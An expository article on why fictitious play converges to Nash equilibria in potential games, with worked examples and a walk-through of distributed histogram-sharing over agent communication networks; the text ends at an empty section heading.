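# Convergence of distributed fictitious play to Nash equilibria in potential games

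## What are potential games, Nash equilibrium and fictitious play?

Fictitious play is a rule for playing the same game repeatedly. Each agent tracks how often every other agent has taken each action, uses those frequencies to predict their next actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. George W. Brown of the RAND Corporation devised the rule around 1950 as a way to compute solutions of games. Control engineers later adopted it because it lets a team of robots or radios coordinate without a central controller. But an agent in such a team can rarely observe all the others. In distributed fictitious play, agents therefore send messages over a network, use them to estimate the frequencies they cannot observe, and respond to the estimates. In potential games, where a single function describes every agent's incentives, the frequencies still converge to a Nash equilibrium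 as long as the network and the estimates meet certain conditions.

### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

In a finite game, each of N agents chooses from a finite set of actions. A profile a lists one action per agent, and agent i's payoff uᵢ(a) depends on the whole profile. An agent can play a pure strategy, which is a single fixed action, or a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution pᵢ from which it draws its action. Nash's 1950 note *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* set games up this way.

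The agents draw independently, so the probability of a profile is a product, and agent i's expected payoff is

uᵢ(p) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · Πⱼ pⱼ(aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all profiles and the product over all agents. Each agent contributes exactly one factor to each term. Expected payoff is therefore linear in each agent's strategy separately. With p₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i, and k for a single action of agent i,

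uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) = Σₖ pᵢ(k) · uᵢ(k, p₋ᵢ)

which is just a weighted average of what the single actions would pay. (It is not linear in all the strategies together. If two agents shift their probabilities at once, the product of the two shifts comes in as well.)

A best response is an action that maximises an agent's expected payoff given what it believes the others play. The expected payoff from mixing actions is a weighted average of their individual expected payoffs, so mixing can never do better than the best single action. It does equally well only if every action in the mix is a best response.

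A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone:

uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(qᵢ, p₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every strategy qᵢ.

A Nash equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its strategy alone lowers its own payoff. Strict equilibria are always pure, because an agent that mixes is indifferent between the actions it mixes.

### Potential games

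A game is an exact potential game if some function Φ on profiles satisfies

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every pair of its actions, and every choice of actions by the others. Whenever one agent changes its action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The word "exact" separates these games from two looser kinds, which Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, defines for two agents: weighted potential games, where the two sides need agree only up to a positive factor for each agent, and ordinal ones, where only the signs must agree.

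The agents' payoffs can differ, because the equation constrains only how each agent's own choice affects its payoff. Adding to agent i's payoff any amount that depends only on the others' actions leaves the left-hand side unchanged. The equation also holds for mixed strategies, since it holds for every combination of the others' actions and therefore on average over them.

Potential games always have a pure equilibrium. There are finitely many profiles, so Φ has a maximum at some profile. No agent can raise Φ by changing its action there, so by the equation no agent can raise its own payoff that way. By the weighted-average argument, mixing actions cannot raise its payoff either. *Congestion Games* (Endriss, 2024) gives this proof and credits the theorem to Monderer and Shapley's 1996 paper on potential games.

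However, a pure equilibrium need not maximise Φ. It only requires that no *single* agent can raise Φ, and two or three agents moving together might still raise it a great deal. Eksin and Ribeiro (2016), in *Distributed Fictitious Play for Optimal Behavior of Multi-Agent Systems with Incomplete Information*, take Φ to be the objective that a central coordinator would maximise for the whole team, and they warn that the game may have other equilibria that are not optimal. So convergence to equilibrium alone does not guarantee the engineer the best outcome.

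Many games have no potential. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. If both coins start as heads, the losing agent gains 2 by turning over its coin. The other agent is then losing and gains 2 by doing the same. After four such turns, both coins show heads again. A potential would have risen by 8 over these turns, which is impossible because it must have the same value whenever both coins show heads.

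Congestion games are the standard example of games that do have one. Drivers choose between roads, say, and the delay cᵣ(n) on road r depends only on the number n of drivers who use it. Each driver's payoff is minus the delay. With nᵣ drivers on road r, the potential is

Φ(a) = −Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)]

To see why, suppose one driver moves from road r to road s. The sum for r loses its last term, cᵣ(nᵣ), which is the driver's old delay. The sum for s gains the term cₛ(nₛ + 1), which is the driver's new delay. No other term in Φ changes, so the change in Φ equals the change in that driver's payoff.

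However, this Φ is not minus the total delay. Suppose one road always takes 21 minutes and the other takes 10 minutes for each car on it. If two drivers both take the second road, Φ = −30 and the total delay is 40 minutes. If they take different roads, Φ = −31 and the total delay is 31 minutes, so the slower arrangement maximises Φ. A designer who can choose the payoffs avoids this by making Φ equal to the objective.

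### Fictitious play

Let f(j,t) be the empirical frequency of agent j, the share of rounds up to t in which j took each action, and let f(t) be the profile of these for all N agents. In the first round the agents act arbitrarily. After that, every agent i takes an action that maximises uᵢ(k, f₋ᵢ(t)), with any rule at all for breaking ties. If a(t+1) records the new actions as vectors, with a 1 in the place of the action taken and 0 elsewhere, then the new frequencies are the old total plus the new actions, divided by the new number of rounds:

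f(t+1) = [t · f(t) + a(t+1)] / (t+1) = f(t) + (a(t+1) − f(t)) / (t+1)

An agent can therefore store the current frequencies and discard the history. (The step is 1/t in Eksin and Ribeiro's version of the recursion only because their frequencies at round t cover actions through round t−1.) The step shrinks over time, so one new action can shift a frequency by at most 1/11 after 10 rounds and at most 1/1,001 after 1,000 rounds. But the sum of the steps, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, is infinite, so later actions can always outweigh early ones.

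The forecast is naive because each agent acts as if its opponents followed fixed, independent mixed strategies, while the opponents are adjusting too, as Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2013) point out in *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play*. Still, if the frequencies converge, the forecast becomes right in the long run, and the limit must be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose f(t) converges to p, and some action of agent i is not a best response to p₋ᵢ. Expected payoffs are continuous, so from some round onward the action is not a best response to f₋ᵢ(t) either. Agent i stops taking it, and the action's frequency falls to zero. So p puts weight only on best responses, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is harder to establish whether the frequencies approach equilibrium at all.

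### Brown, Robinson and Shapley

In *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, Brown (1949) looked for dynamical systems whose steady states solve a game, including some suited to digital computers. The name "fictitious play" comes from Brown's 1951 chapter, *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play*. Brown considered two-person zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value v, the expected payoff that the first agent can guarantee and that the second can prevent it from exceeding. At any round, the best replies to the two agents' action frequencies give an upper and a lower bound on v, and Brown conjectured that both bounds converge to v.

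Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, by induction on the size of the payoff table. The proof divides time into long windows. If every action of both agents is a best response at some point in a window, the gap between the agents' accumulated best payoffs at the window's end is at most a fixed multiple of its length. If some action is never a best response in the window, play matches that of a smaller game without that action, for which the result already holds, so the gap grows only slowly. In both cases, the gap per round goes to zero.

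In Brown's original version of fictitious play, the agents update in turn, as Berger found by going back to the texts. In almost all later work, they update simultaneously. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

In 1961, Miyasawa showed that fictitious play converges in every game with two agents and two actions each, though Berger notes that this result relies on a particular tie-breaking rule. In 1964, Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that it can fail to converge when each agent has three actions. In the simplest version of his example, the row agent gets 1 if both agents choose the same number, and the column agent gets 1 if the choices (row first) are 1 and 3, 2 and 1, or 3 and 2. Each gets 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both agents play each action with probability 1/3.

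If the agents start at (1,1), the column agent eventually switches to 3, because it prefers 3 against a row agent who plays 1. Once the column agent has played 3 often enough, the row agent switches to 3 to match it. Play then moves from (3,3) through (3,2), (2,2) and (2,1) back to (1,1), and the cycle repeats forever. Each switch has to wait until recent play outweighs a longer past, so the runs between switches grow exponentially. In the limit, each run lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before and makes up nearly a third of all rounds played by the time it ends. The averages of past play therefore never converge. They approach a six-sided loop around the equilibrium and stay at least a fixed distance from it.

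Shapley's proof covers a family of payoffs with the same ordering, so the failure does not depend on the exact numbers, nor does it depend on how ties are broken. In Shapley's view, fictitious play fails only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. The cycle also shows that this game has no potential. The agent who moves gains 1 at each of the six switches, so Φ would have to rise by 6 and yet return to its starting value. Any general convergence theorem has to restrict the class of games, and one exists for potential games, which rule out such cycles.

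### A three-agent example

Suppose three agents each choose A or B. In each pair, both agents get 2 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B, and nothing if they differ. An agent's payoff is the sum over its two pairs. The potential Φ includes each matching pair once, so it equals twice the number of pairs matched on A plus the number matched on B.

| Agents playing A | Payoff to each A-agent | Payoff to each B-agent | Φ |
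|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 2 | 3 |

For instance, if one agent leaves all-A, its payoff drops from 4 to 0 and Φ drops from 6 to 2, a change of 4 in both. The two changes are also equal in the other rows.

Let s be the sum of the other two agents' frequencies of A, a number between 0 and 2. Playing A has expected payoff 2s and playing B has expected payoff 2 − s. So the best response is A if s is more than 2/3, B if s is less, and either if s is 2/3.

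The game has exactly three Nash equilibria. All-A and all-B are both strict. In the third, every agent plays A with probability 1/3, so s = 2/3 for everyone and each agent is indifferent, with an expected payoff of 4/3. No other pure profile is an equilibrium, because in a two-to-one split the odd one out gains by joining the majority. An agent who mixes needs the other two agents' probabilities of A to sum to exactly 2/3, which is impossible if both of them are pure. If just one of them is pure, it must play B, and both mixing agents must play A with probability 2/3, but then the pure agent faces s = 4/3 and would rather play A. If all three mix, the only solution is 1/3 each. All-B is inferior but stable, since everyone would get twice as much at all-A, but any agent who tries A alone falls from 2 to 0.

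Suppose the first round is A, B, B. Agent 1 faces s = 0 and plays B next. Agents 2 and 3 each face s = 1 and play A. After two rounds every agent has played A half the time, so everyone faces s = 1 and all three play A from then on. Each agent plays B only once, so its frequency of A after t ≥ 2 rounds is 1 − 1/t, which tends to 1. If the first round is B, B, B instead, every agent faces s = 0 and keeps playing B.

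### What the agents can see

Everything above assumes that every agent knows every other agent's frequencies at every round, which is a strong assumption for the intended applications. Eksin and Ribeiro's examples include a team of robots that must spread out over a set of targets, and Swenson, Kar and Xavier's example is a set of cognitive radios, which adapt their use of the airwaves to one another. A robot or radio may directly observe a few others nearby, but it can learn about the rest only if others send it the information. This takes time and bandwidth, and the amount of information to send grows with the size of the team. In *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms*, Swenson, Kar and colleagues (2016) write that instant access to all the information needed for a best response is often "extremely impractical" in large distributed systems.

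The communication network is a graph with one node per agent, where a link from j to i means that i can receive messages from j. The agents who can send to i directly are i's neighbours. If all links run both ways, the network is connected when some path joins every pair of agents. If some links run only one way, the network is strongly connected when messages can travel, possibly through others, from every agent to every other. For example, the one-way ring 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 is strongly connected, but it would not be without the link from 3 to 1, because agent 1 would receive no messages.

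The network need not match who affects whose payoff. If the three agents in the example are connected in a line, 1 – 2 – 3, agents 1 and 3 have no link, yet each one's payoff depends on what the other does. If agent 1 knows only that agent 2 has played A half the time, it cannot determine its best response, which is A if agent 3's frequency of A is above 1/6 and B if it is below.

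## Why does fictitious play converge when every agent sees every action?

Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved that in every finite potential game the distance between f(t) and the set of Nash equilibria tends to zero. This holds whatever the agents do in the first round and however they break ties afterwards.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent raises Φ by best-responding, and Φ cannot rise without limit because it has a maximum. But the agents all move at once, which can prevent the increase, and their steps shrink, so Φ could stop rising before play reaches an equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley stated some of the intermediate claims without proof. Lambert, Epelman and Smith (2003) supplied the missing details in *A Fictitious Play Approach to Large-Scale Optimization*.

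The proof measures how far play is from equilibrium by the equilibrium gap

β(t) = Σᵢ [ maxₖ uᵢ(k, f₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(f(t)) ]

Each term is the amount agent i could gain by best-responding to the others' frequencies instead of following its own. No term is negative, because the payoff from following its own frequencies is a weighted average of the payoffs from single actions, which can't exceed the largest of them. So β(t) is zero only if every term is zero, which happens exactly when f(t) is a Nash equilibrium.

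### Step 1: Give every agent the same payoff

For any two actions k and l of agent i, and any strategies p₋ᵢ of the others, the potential equation gives

uᵢ(k, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(l, p₋ᵢ) = Φ(k, p₋ᵢ) − Φ(l, p₋ᵢ)

So uᵢ and Φ rank agent i's actions in the same order, whatever the others play. A second game with the same agents and actions, in which everyone's payoff is Φ, therefore has the same best responses. This means that any sequence of actions that follows fictitious play in the first game also follows it in the second, and that the two games have the same equilibria. Swenson and colleagues use this replacement to extend a convergence proof from games with a common payoff to potential games. The gap β(t) is also the same in both games, because it sums gains that are differences of the kind in the equation.

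In the three-agent example, each agent receives 4 when all play A, while Φ is 6. But if the other two agents' frequencies of A sum to s, switching from B to A changes both an agent's payoff and Φ by 3s − 2, and the agent's choice depends only on this difference.

This is what Monderer and Shapley mean by "identical interests". A game has identical interests if it has the same best responses to every profile of mixed strategies as some game in which all agents have the same payoff. The remaining four steps use only Φ.

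### Step 2: Expand the change in Φ

The step size is λ = 1/(t+1), and dᵢ = a(i,t+1) − f(i,t) is the difference between agent i's new action and its old frequency. The frequencies of all agents then update at once by f(i,t+1) = f(i,t) + λdᵢ.

With two agents, linearity in each strategy lets us multiply out Φ like a product of two brackets:

Φ(f₁ + λd₁, f₂ + λd₂) = Φ(f₁, f₂) + λΦ(d₁, f₂) + λΦ(f₁, d₂) + λ²Φ(d₁, d₂)

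Here Φ(d₁, f₂) is shorthand for Φ(a₁, f₂) − Φ(f₁, f₂), which is what agent 1 gains by playing its new action instead of following its old frequency. The new action is a best response, so this is the largest gain available to agent 1, and it is agent 1's term in β(t). The same holds for agent 2, so the two middle terms add up to λβ(t).

With N agents there are more products, but the pattern is the same. The terms with a single d add up to β(t)/(t+1), and every other term contains at least two factors of λ:

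Φ(f(t+1)) − Φ(f(t)) = β(t)/(t+1) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ C/(t+1)²

Let L be the largest absolute value of Φ. Splitting each dᵢ into its two parts, the new action and the old frequency, gives a full expansion of 3ᴺ terms. Of these, 3ᴺ − 2N − 1 have two or more factors of λ, and each of those has absolute value at most L/(t+1)². So C = 3ᴺL is large enough.

The error would be of order 1/t² for any smooth function, but the first-order part depends on Φ being linear in each agent's strategy. If Φ were curved in agent i's strategy, its slope toward the new action would not generally equal the gain from switching fully to that action, and the slopes would not sum to β(t).

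The three-agent example shows the sizes involved. If xᵢ is agent i's frequency of A, then

Φ = 3(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 3

and the run that starts with A, B, B goes as follows.

| t | Frequencies of A | Φ(f(t)) | β(t) | β(t)/(t+1) | e(t) | Change in Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 each | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 each | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
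| 10 | 0.9 each | 4.89 | 1.02 | 0.0927 | 0.0007 | 0.0935 |

In round 2, agent 1 moves away from A while the other two move towards it. Their moves partly undo each other, so Φ rises by less than the sum of the individual gains. The gap rises from 1.5 to 2 before it declines. By round 10 the error is negligible.

### Step 3: Add up the changes

Rearranging the expansion gives

β(t)/(t+1) ≤ Φ(f(t+1)) − Φ(f(t)) + C/(t+1)²

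Now add this up over the rounds from 1 to T. The differences in Φ cancel except for the first and last values, which leaves Φ(f(T+1)) − Φ(f(1)). That is at most 2L. The numbers 1/(t+1)² add up to less than 1, however many rounds there are. So

Σ β(t)/(t+1) ≤ 2L + C

for every T. The terms are never negative, so the infinite sum converges. The sum of β(t)/t converges too, because β(t)/t is at most twice β(t)/(t+1).

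Without a potential, the sum of β(t)/t can be infinite. In Shapley's three-action game, the frequencies stay at least a fixed distance from the only equilibrium, so the gap β(t) stays above some positive number. The sum is infinite because the sum of 1/t is. In a potential game, the same behaviour would eventually push Φ above its maximum.

### Why a rising potential is not enough

It is tempting to stop here and argue that Φ rises until the agents reach an equilibrium. This fails for two reasons.

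First, Φ can fall. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so Φ is their common payoff. They start with A and B. Each then switches to match what the other did, so they play B and A. Now each has played A half the time, Φ(f(2)) is 1/2, and both are indifferent. If they next play A and B, which are best responses, their frequencies of A become 2/3 and 1/3, and Φ drops to 4/9. The gap was zero, so the whole change came from the error term. This could not happen if the agents updated their frequencies one at a time, each responding to the latest frequencies, because each change in Φ would then equal one agent's gain times its step.

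The second, more serious problem is that the bound from step 3 alone doesn't force the gap to converge to zero. Φ(f(t)) converges because the gap terms and the errors both have finite sums. But the step size is 1/(t+1), so the changes in Φ shrink to zero whether or not the gap does. If the steps had a fixed size, a gap that kept returning to 1 would add a fixed amount to Φ each time and soon push it above its maximum. With shrinking steps, the bound would allow a gap of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a gap of zero in all other rounds. The sum of β(t)/t would then be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, even though the gap kept returning to 1.

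The rest of the proof rules out such spikes by showing that they must be rare (step 4) and cannot be brief (step 5).

### Step 4: Show that large gaps are rare

Kronecker's lemma says that if the sum of x(t)/t converges, then the average of x(1), …, x(T) tends to zero. For a sequence without negative terms, such as β(t), the proof is short. Split the average at some round m:

[β(1) + … + β(T)] / T ≤ [β(1) + … + β(m−1)] / T + Σ β(t)/t

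where the last sum runs over all t ≥ m. (The inequality holds because 1/T ≤ 1/t for every t up to T.) Since the whole sum converges, its tail is as small as desired if m is large enough. With m fixed, the first part on the right tends to zero as T grows. So the average gap tends to zero.

(One lemma in Eksin and Ribeiro's paper has the average of β(t)/t here instead of β(t). That must be a misprint, because the average of β(t)/t tends to zero for any bounded gap. Their main proof uses the correct average.)

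A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone. In any round where f(t) is not an ε-equilibrium, at least one term of β(t) exceeds ε, and the others are not negative, so β(t) > ε. If this happens in n of the first T rounds, the gaps add up to more than nε, so

n/T ≤ [β(1) + … + β(T)] / (εT)

The right-hand side tends to zero. For any ε, however small, the share of rounds in which f(t) is not an ε-equilibrium therefore vanishes.

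However, the theorem is about distance from equilibrium, while an ε-equilibrium is defined by small gains. For any δ > 0, the profiles at distance δ or more from every Nash equilibrium form a closed and bounded set. On this set, the largest gain available to any single agent is continuous, and it is positive everywhere because the set contains no equilibrium, so it has a positive minimum. If ε is smaller than that minimum, no profile in the set is an ε-equilibrium. The share of rounds in which f(t) is at distance δ or more from every equilibrium therefore vanishes as well.

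### Step 5: Show that late excursions last too long

The frequencies could still, in principle, make an occasional trip away from equilibrium. What prevents this is how slowly they move. Let M be the largest distance between any two profiles. Between rounds T and t, the agents add t − T new actions to a record of length t, so

distance between f(t) and f(T) ≤ M · (t − T)/t

Suppose that at some round T the frequencies are at distance 2δ or more from every equilibrium. To get within δ of an equilibrium, they must move at least δ. By the inequality, this takes more than cT rounds, where c = δ/M. So the frequencies stay at distance δ or more from every equilibrium for at least cT of the first (1 + c)T rounds, which is a share of at least c/(1 + c).

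This share does not depend on T. If such excursions never stopped, the share of rounds spent away from equilibrium would keep returning to at least c/(1 + c), which contradicts step 4. So the frequencies eventually stay within 2δ of the set of equilibria. Since δ was arbitrary, their distance from this set tends to zero.

In the three-agent example, M is √6, or about 2.45. If the frequencies were 0.2 away from every equilibrium at round 10,000, they would stay at least 0.1 away for another 408 rounds. If they were 0.2 away at round 1,000,000, they would stay at least 0.1 away for more than 40,000 rounds.

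Monderer and Shapley sketched this last step for fictitious play. Lambert and colleagues point out that it holds for any sequence of actions, because it uses only the fact that frequencies are averages. It also makes Kronecker's lemma unnecessary. During an excursion from T to (1 + c)T, the gap stays above some fixed ε, so the excursion adds at least about εc/(1 + c) to the sum of β(t)/t. Infinitely many separate excursions would make the sum infinite, which contradicts step 3.

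### Which equilibrium, and how ties matter

The theorem shows only that f(t) approaches the *set* of equilibria, not that it approaches a particular one. Lambert and colleagues show that it does if the game has finitely many equilibria, which is true of all but degenerate games. Because the frequencies move in ever smaller steps, they could not keep moving between two isolated equilibria without passing through the space between them infinitely often. They would then have a limit point there that is not an equilibrium, which contradicts the theorem. The three-agent example has three equilibria, so every run converges to one of them.

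The limit need not maximise Φ, and it need not be pure. In the two-agent matching game, if one agent starts with A and the other with B, they can both switch actions every round and miscoordinate forever, so that both frequencies of A tend to 1/2. This is an equilibrium, but Φ is 1/2 there, compared with 1 when both always play A. It is also a saddle point, since Φ rises if both agents shift a little towards A and falls if they shift in opposite directions. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, note that mixed equilibria of potential games must be saddle points, which tends to make them unstable. In the continuous-time version of fictitious play that they study, play can reach a mixed equilibrium, stay there for an indeterminate time and then leave.

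Something similar can happen in rounds. After two rounds of the matching game, f(2) is the mixed equilibrium, and each agent is indifferent. If both play A next, each has played A in two of three rounds, and both play A from then on. So how the agents break ties can determine which equilibrium they approach.

In a game with an exact potential, no tie-breaking rule can prevent fictitious play from approaching an equilibrium, even one chosen for that purpose. Ties enter the proof only in step 2, where the gain from agent i's new action must be the largest available. All best responses give the same largest gain, so it makes no difference which one the agent takes or whether it uses the same rule every time. Berger reports that Monderer and Sela found a game with two agents and two actions each in which ties can prevent fictitious play from converging. By the theorem, that game cannot have an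 exact potential.

The same step allows some error. Lambert and colleagues show that play still converges when agents take actions slightly worse than a best response, provided the losses shrink fast enough. The distributed versions of fictitious play rely on a similar argument.

The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-agent games with a common payoff in which this time grows exponentially with the number of actions, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

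### Weighted and ordinal potentials

In a weighted potential game, agent i's payoff changes by a positive weight wᵢ times the change in Φ. The weights might differ, for example, because one agent counts its payoff in cents and another in dollars. Multiplying by a positive number does not change how an agent ranks its actions, even when payoffs are averaged over the others' actions. Step 1 therefore still works, as do the later steps if β(t) is measured in units of Φ. This means Monderer and Shapley's theorem covers these games too.

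An ordinal potential matches the sign of an agent's gain from switching actions but not necessarily its size, and the size matters when the agent responds to a mixture. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 3 when its opponent plays A, and prefers B to A by 1 when its opponent plays B, while the corresponding differences in Φ are both 1, so the signs agree. If the opponent has played A in 40% of rounds, the agent expects to gain 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 by choosing A over B, while Φ changes by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The agent's best response therefore lowers Φ, and step 1 fails.

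A different Φ might suit this agent better, but in most ordinal potential games no single Φ suits every agent. Berger compares weighted and ordinal potential games among two-agent games where one agent has at least two actions and the other at least three. The weighted potential games have measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not form one. The ordinal potential games include an open set, so many of them remain ordinal potential games after any small enough change in the payoffs. An engineer who writes the payoffs can make the potential exact, but when payoffs come from measurement or from people's preferences, an ordinal potential is a more realistic hope.

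### Agents who move in turn

Berger proved that fictitious play always converges to a pure Nash equilibrium in nondegenerate ordinal potential games when the two agents take turns, as in Brown's original rule. In each round, the row agent acts, and then the column agent responds to a record that already includes that action. A game is nondegenerate here if no agent is indifferent between two of its actions when the other agent plays a single fixed action.

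The proof compares values of the ordinal potential Φ without adding or averaging them. Suppose the row agent plays i, the column agent plays j, and the row agent then switches to k. Before this play of j was recorded, i was at least as good as k against the frequencies of the column agent's past actions. Afterwards, k was at least as good as i. Only the weight on j increased, so k must be at least as good as i against j, and nondegeneracy makes it strictly better. The move from (i, j) to (k, j) therefore raises Φ.

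The column agent acts next, with k already in its record. If it switches from j to l, then by the same reasoning l is strictly better than j against k, so the move from (k, j) to (k, l) raises the potential Φ again. Since every switch raises Φ and there are only finitely many profiles, the switching has to stop. From then on, both agents repeat the same actions, and those actions form a pure equilibrium. This is stronger than Monderer and Shapley's result, because the actions converge and not just their frequencies.

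This argument fails if the agents move simultaneously. Each agent's new action is better than its old one against the other's old action, but the other may have switched too. In the matching game, agents who play A and B both switch and end up with B and A. Either switch alone would have raised Φ from 0 to 1, but together they leave it at 0. Under Brown's original rule, the second agent would have seen the first one's A and matched it immediately.

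Berger's argument extends to simultaneous play if, from some round onward, the agents never switch in the same round. It also extends to a continuous-time version of fictitious play, as long as the process does not involve mixed strategies. The difficult case is when the agents keep switching in the same round forever. Foster and Young constructed a game in which this happens and the frequencies never converge, but that game has no ordinal potential, so it is not a counterexample for ordinal potential games. In 2007, Berger conjectured that simultaneous fictitious play converges in all but exceptional ordinal potential games.

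## How does an agent estimate the play of agents it cannot observe?

Agents who see only their neighbours can still run fictitious play if they share what they know. In Eksin and Ribeiro's algorithm, often called histogram sharing, each agent keeps a table with a row of action frequencies for every agent in the team. It fills in its neighbours' rows by watching them, and the other rows by averaging the tables its neighbours send. The averaged rows are out of date because information takes several rounds to cross the network. But after many rounds, the frequencies barely change each round, so old values are still nearly right. The tracking error, the distance between an agent's estimate and the true frequency, shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/t, where t is the number of rounds.

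### One round of histogram sharing

Let v(i,j,t) be agent i's estimate, after round t, of agent j's frequencies. Every agent knows its own record, so v(i,i,t) = f(i,t). In round t, agent i does four things:

1. It best-responds to its estimates from the previous round, v(i,j,t−1) for every other agent j.
2. It observes its neighbours' actions, directly or through messages, and updates their frequencies exactly. So v(i,j,t) = f(j,t) for every neighbour j.
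3. It sends its neighbours the table it held at the start of the round, and receives theirs.
4. For every agent j that is not a neighbour, it averages the rows for j in the tables it received:

v(i,j,t) = Σₗ w(i,l) · v(l,j,t−1)

The sum runs over agent i's neighbours l. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and agent i may use different weights for different j. Agent i needs to know its own payoff function but not those of other agents.

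The algorithm assumes that no agent misreports its table to steer the others and that agents exchange messages only once per round. Swenson and colleagues make the same two assumptions in their work on empirical centroid fictitious play. They explain that the second matters because unlimited exchanges between rounds would let agents average until everyone had the exact figures, which would amount to full information.

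A table for N agents with m actions each contains N × m numbers, and each agent sends its table to every neighbour in every round. *Distributed Inertial Best-Response Dynamics* (Swenson, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) gives the same count for a closely related algorithm. For 100 robots choosing among 10 targets, each message contains 1,000 numbers, or 900 if one entry per row is left out, since each row adds up to 1. The table does not grow with t, but both its size and the number of messages grow with the number of agents. A line of N agents sends 2(N − 1) messages per round, so the total traffic per round grows roughly as N².

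Agents can also store or send less information. Tracking only the population's average play would shrink the table to a single row, though this suits only some games. In *Decentralized Inertial Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks* (Aydın and Eksin, 2021), each agent sends only the frequency of its most common action, and only to agents whose estimates it expects to change. In simulations of a target assignment game, this more than halved the attempts to communicate without slowing convergence. However, these agents can all contact one another directly, although any attempt may fail, and their version of fictitious play gives recent actions more weight.

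### Relaying old frequencies

The simplest way to learn about a distant agent j is to copy the row for j from one neighbour closer to j. This is the averaging rule with all the weight on a single neighbour. An agent two links away from j then has j's frequencies from one round ago, an agent three links away has them from two rounds ago, and so on.

A frequency that is d rounds old leaves out the last d of the t actions played so far, so the estimate for any single action is off by at most d/t, as in step 5 of the convergence proof. On a line of 50 agents, the two at the ends are 49 links apart, so their information about each other is 48 rounds old. Their estimates can be off by as much as 0.48 after 100 rounds, but by at most 0.0048 after 10,000.

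Agents that relay rows must decide whose row to copy. If they attach the round number to each row, they can keep the newest. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) uses such time stamps for a different learning rule, in which agents send one-bit signals about whether they were content with the actions they tried in a given phase of play. Each signal refers to one phase, so averaging signals across phases would make no sense, and agents instead forward tables of signals from several recent phases. For the signals to reach everyone, the tables must cover about as many phases as the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two agents who are furthest apart. On simulated networks of diameter 3 or 4 with unreliable links, agents using tables of five phases did nearly as well as those with full communication. With tables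 of three phases, learning was slower and more erratic but still reached the target. Fictitious play doesn't need tables of past phases, since a newer frequency already includes everything in an older one.

### The three-agent example on a line

In the three-agent game from the introduction, suppose the network is the line 1 – 2 – 3. Agent 2 observes both other agents. Agents 1 and 3 observe agent 2 directly, but learn about each other only from agent 2's table, one round late. Agents 1 and 3 have one neighbour each, so averaging and relaying are the same here.

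An agent's best response is A if the other two agents' frequencies of A add up to more than 2/3, and B if they add up to less. Suppose the three agents play A, B and B in round 1, and all have correct estimates afterward. The last column of the table below gives each agent's estimate of this sum, which determines its next action.

| Round | Actions of 1, 2, 3 | True frequencies of A | Agent 1's estimate of 3 | Agent 3's estimate of 1 | Sums for 1, 2, 3 |
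|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, B | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| 3 | B, A, A | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.17, 1, 1.17 |
| 4 | A, A, A | 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.42, 1.25, 1.08 |
| 5 | A, A, A | 3/5, 4/5, 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.55, 1.4, 1.3 |

The first two rounds are the same as with full information, under which all three agents would play A from round 3 on. But agent 1 doesn't yet know that agent 3 has played A. It adds 1/2 for agent 2 and an outdated 0 for agent 3, and because the sum is less than 2/3, it plays B again. This lowers agent 1's payoff in round 3 by 4 and the other two agents' payoffs by 2 each.

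By the end of round 3, the information has reached agent 1, which now estimates agent 3's frequency at 1/2. All three agents play A from round 4 on. Because of the delay, agent 1 has played B twice instead of once, so its frequency of A is 1 − 2/t instead of 1 − 1/t. Both tend to 1, so the delay does not change the limit.

Agent 1's estimate of agent 3 is off by 1/2 after round 2, which equals the bound d/t with d = 1 and t = 2. After round 5, it is off by 1/20. Once agent 3 has settled on A, the error is 1/(t(t − 1)), which is much smaller than the bound because the frequency has almost stopped changing.

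### What averaging does to an estimate

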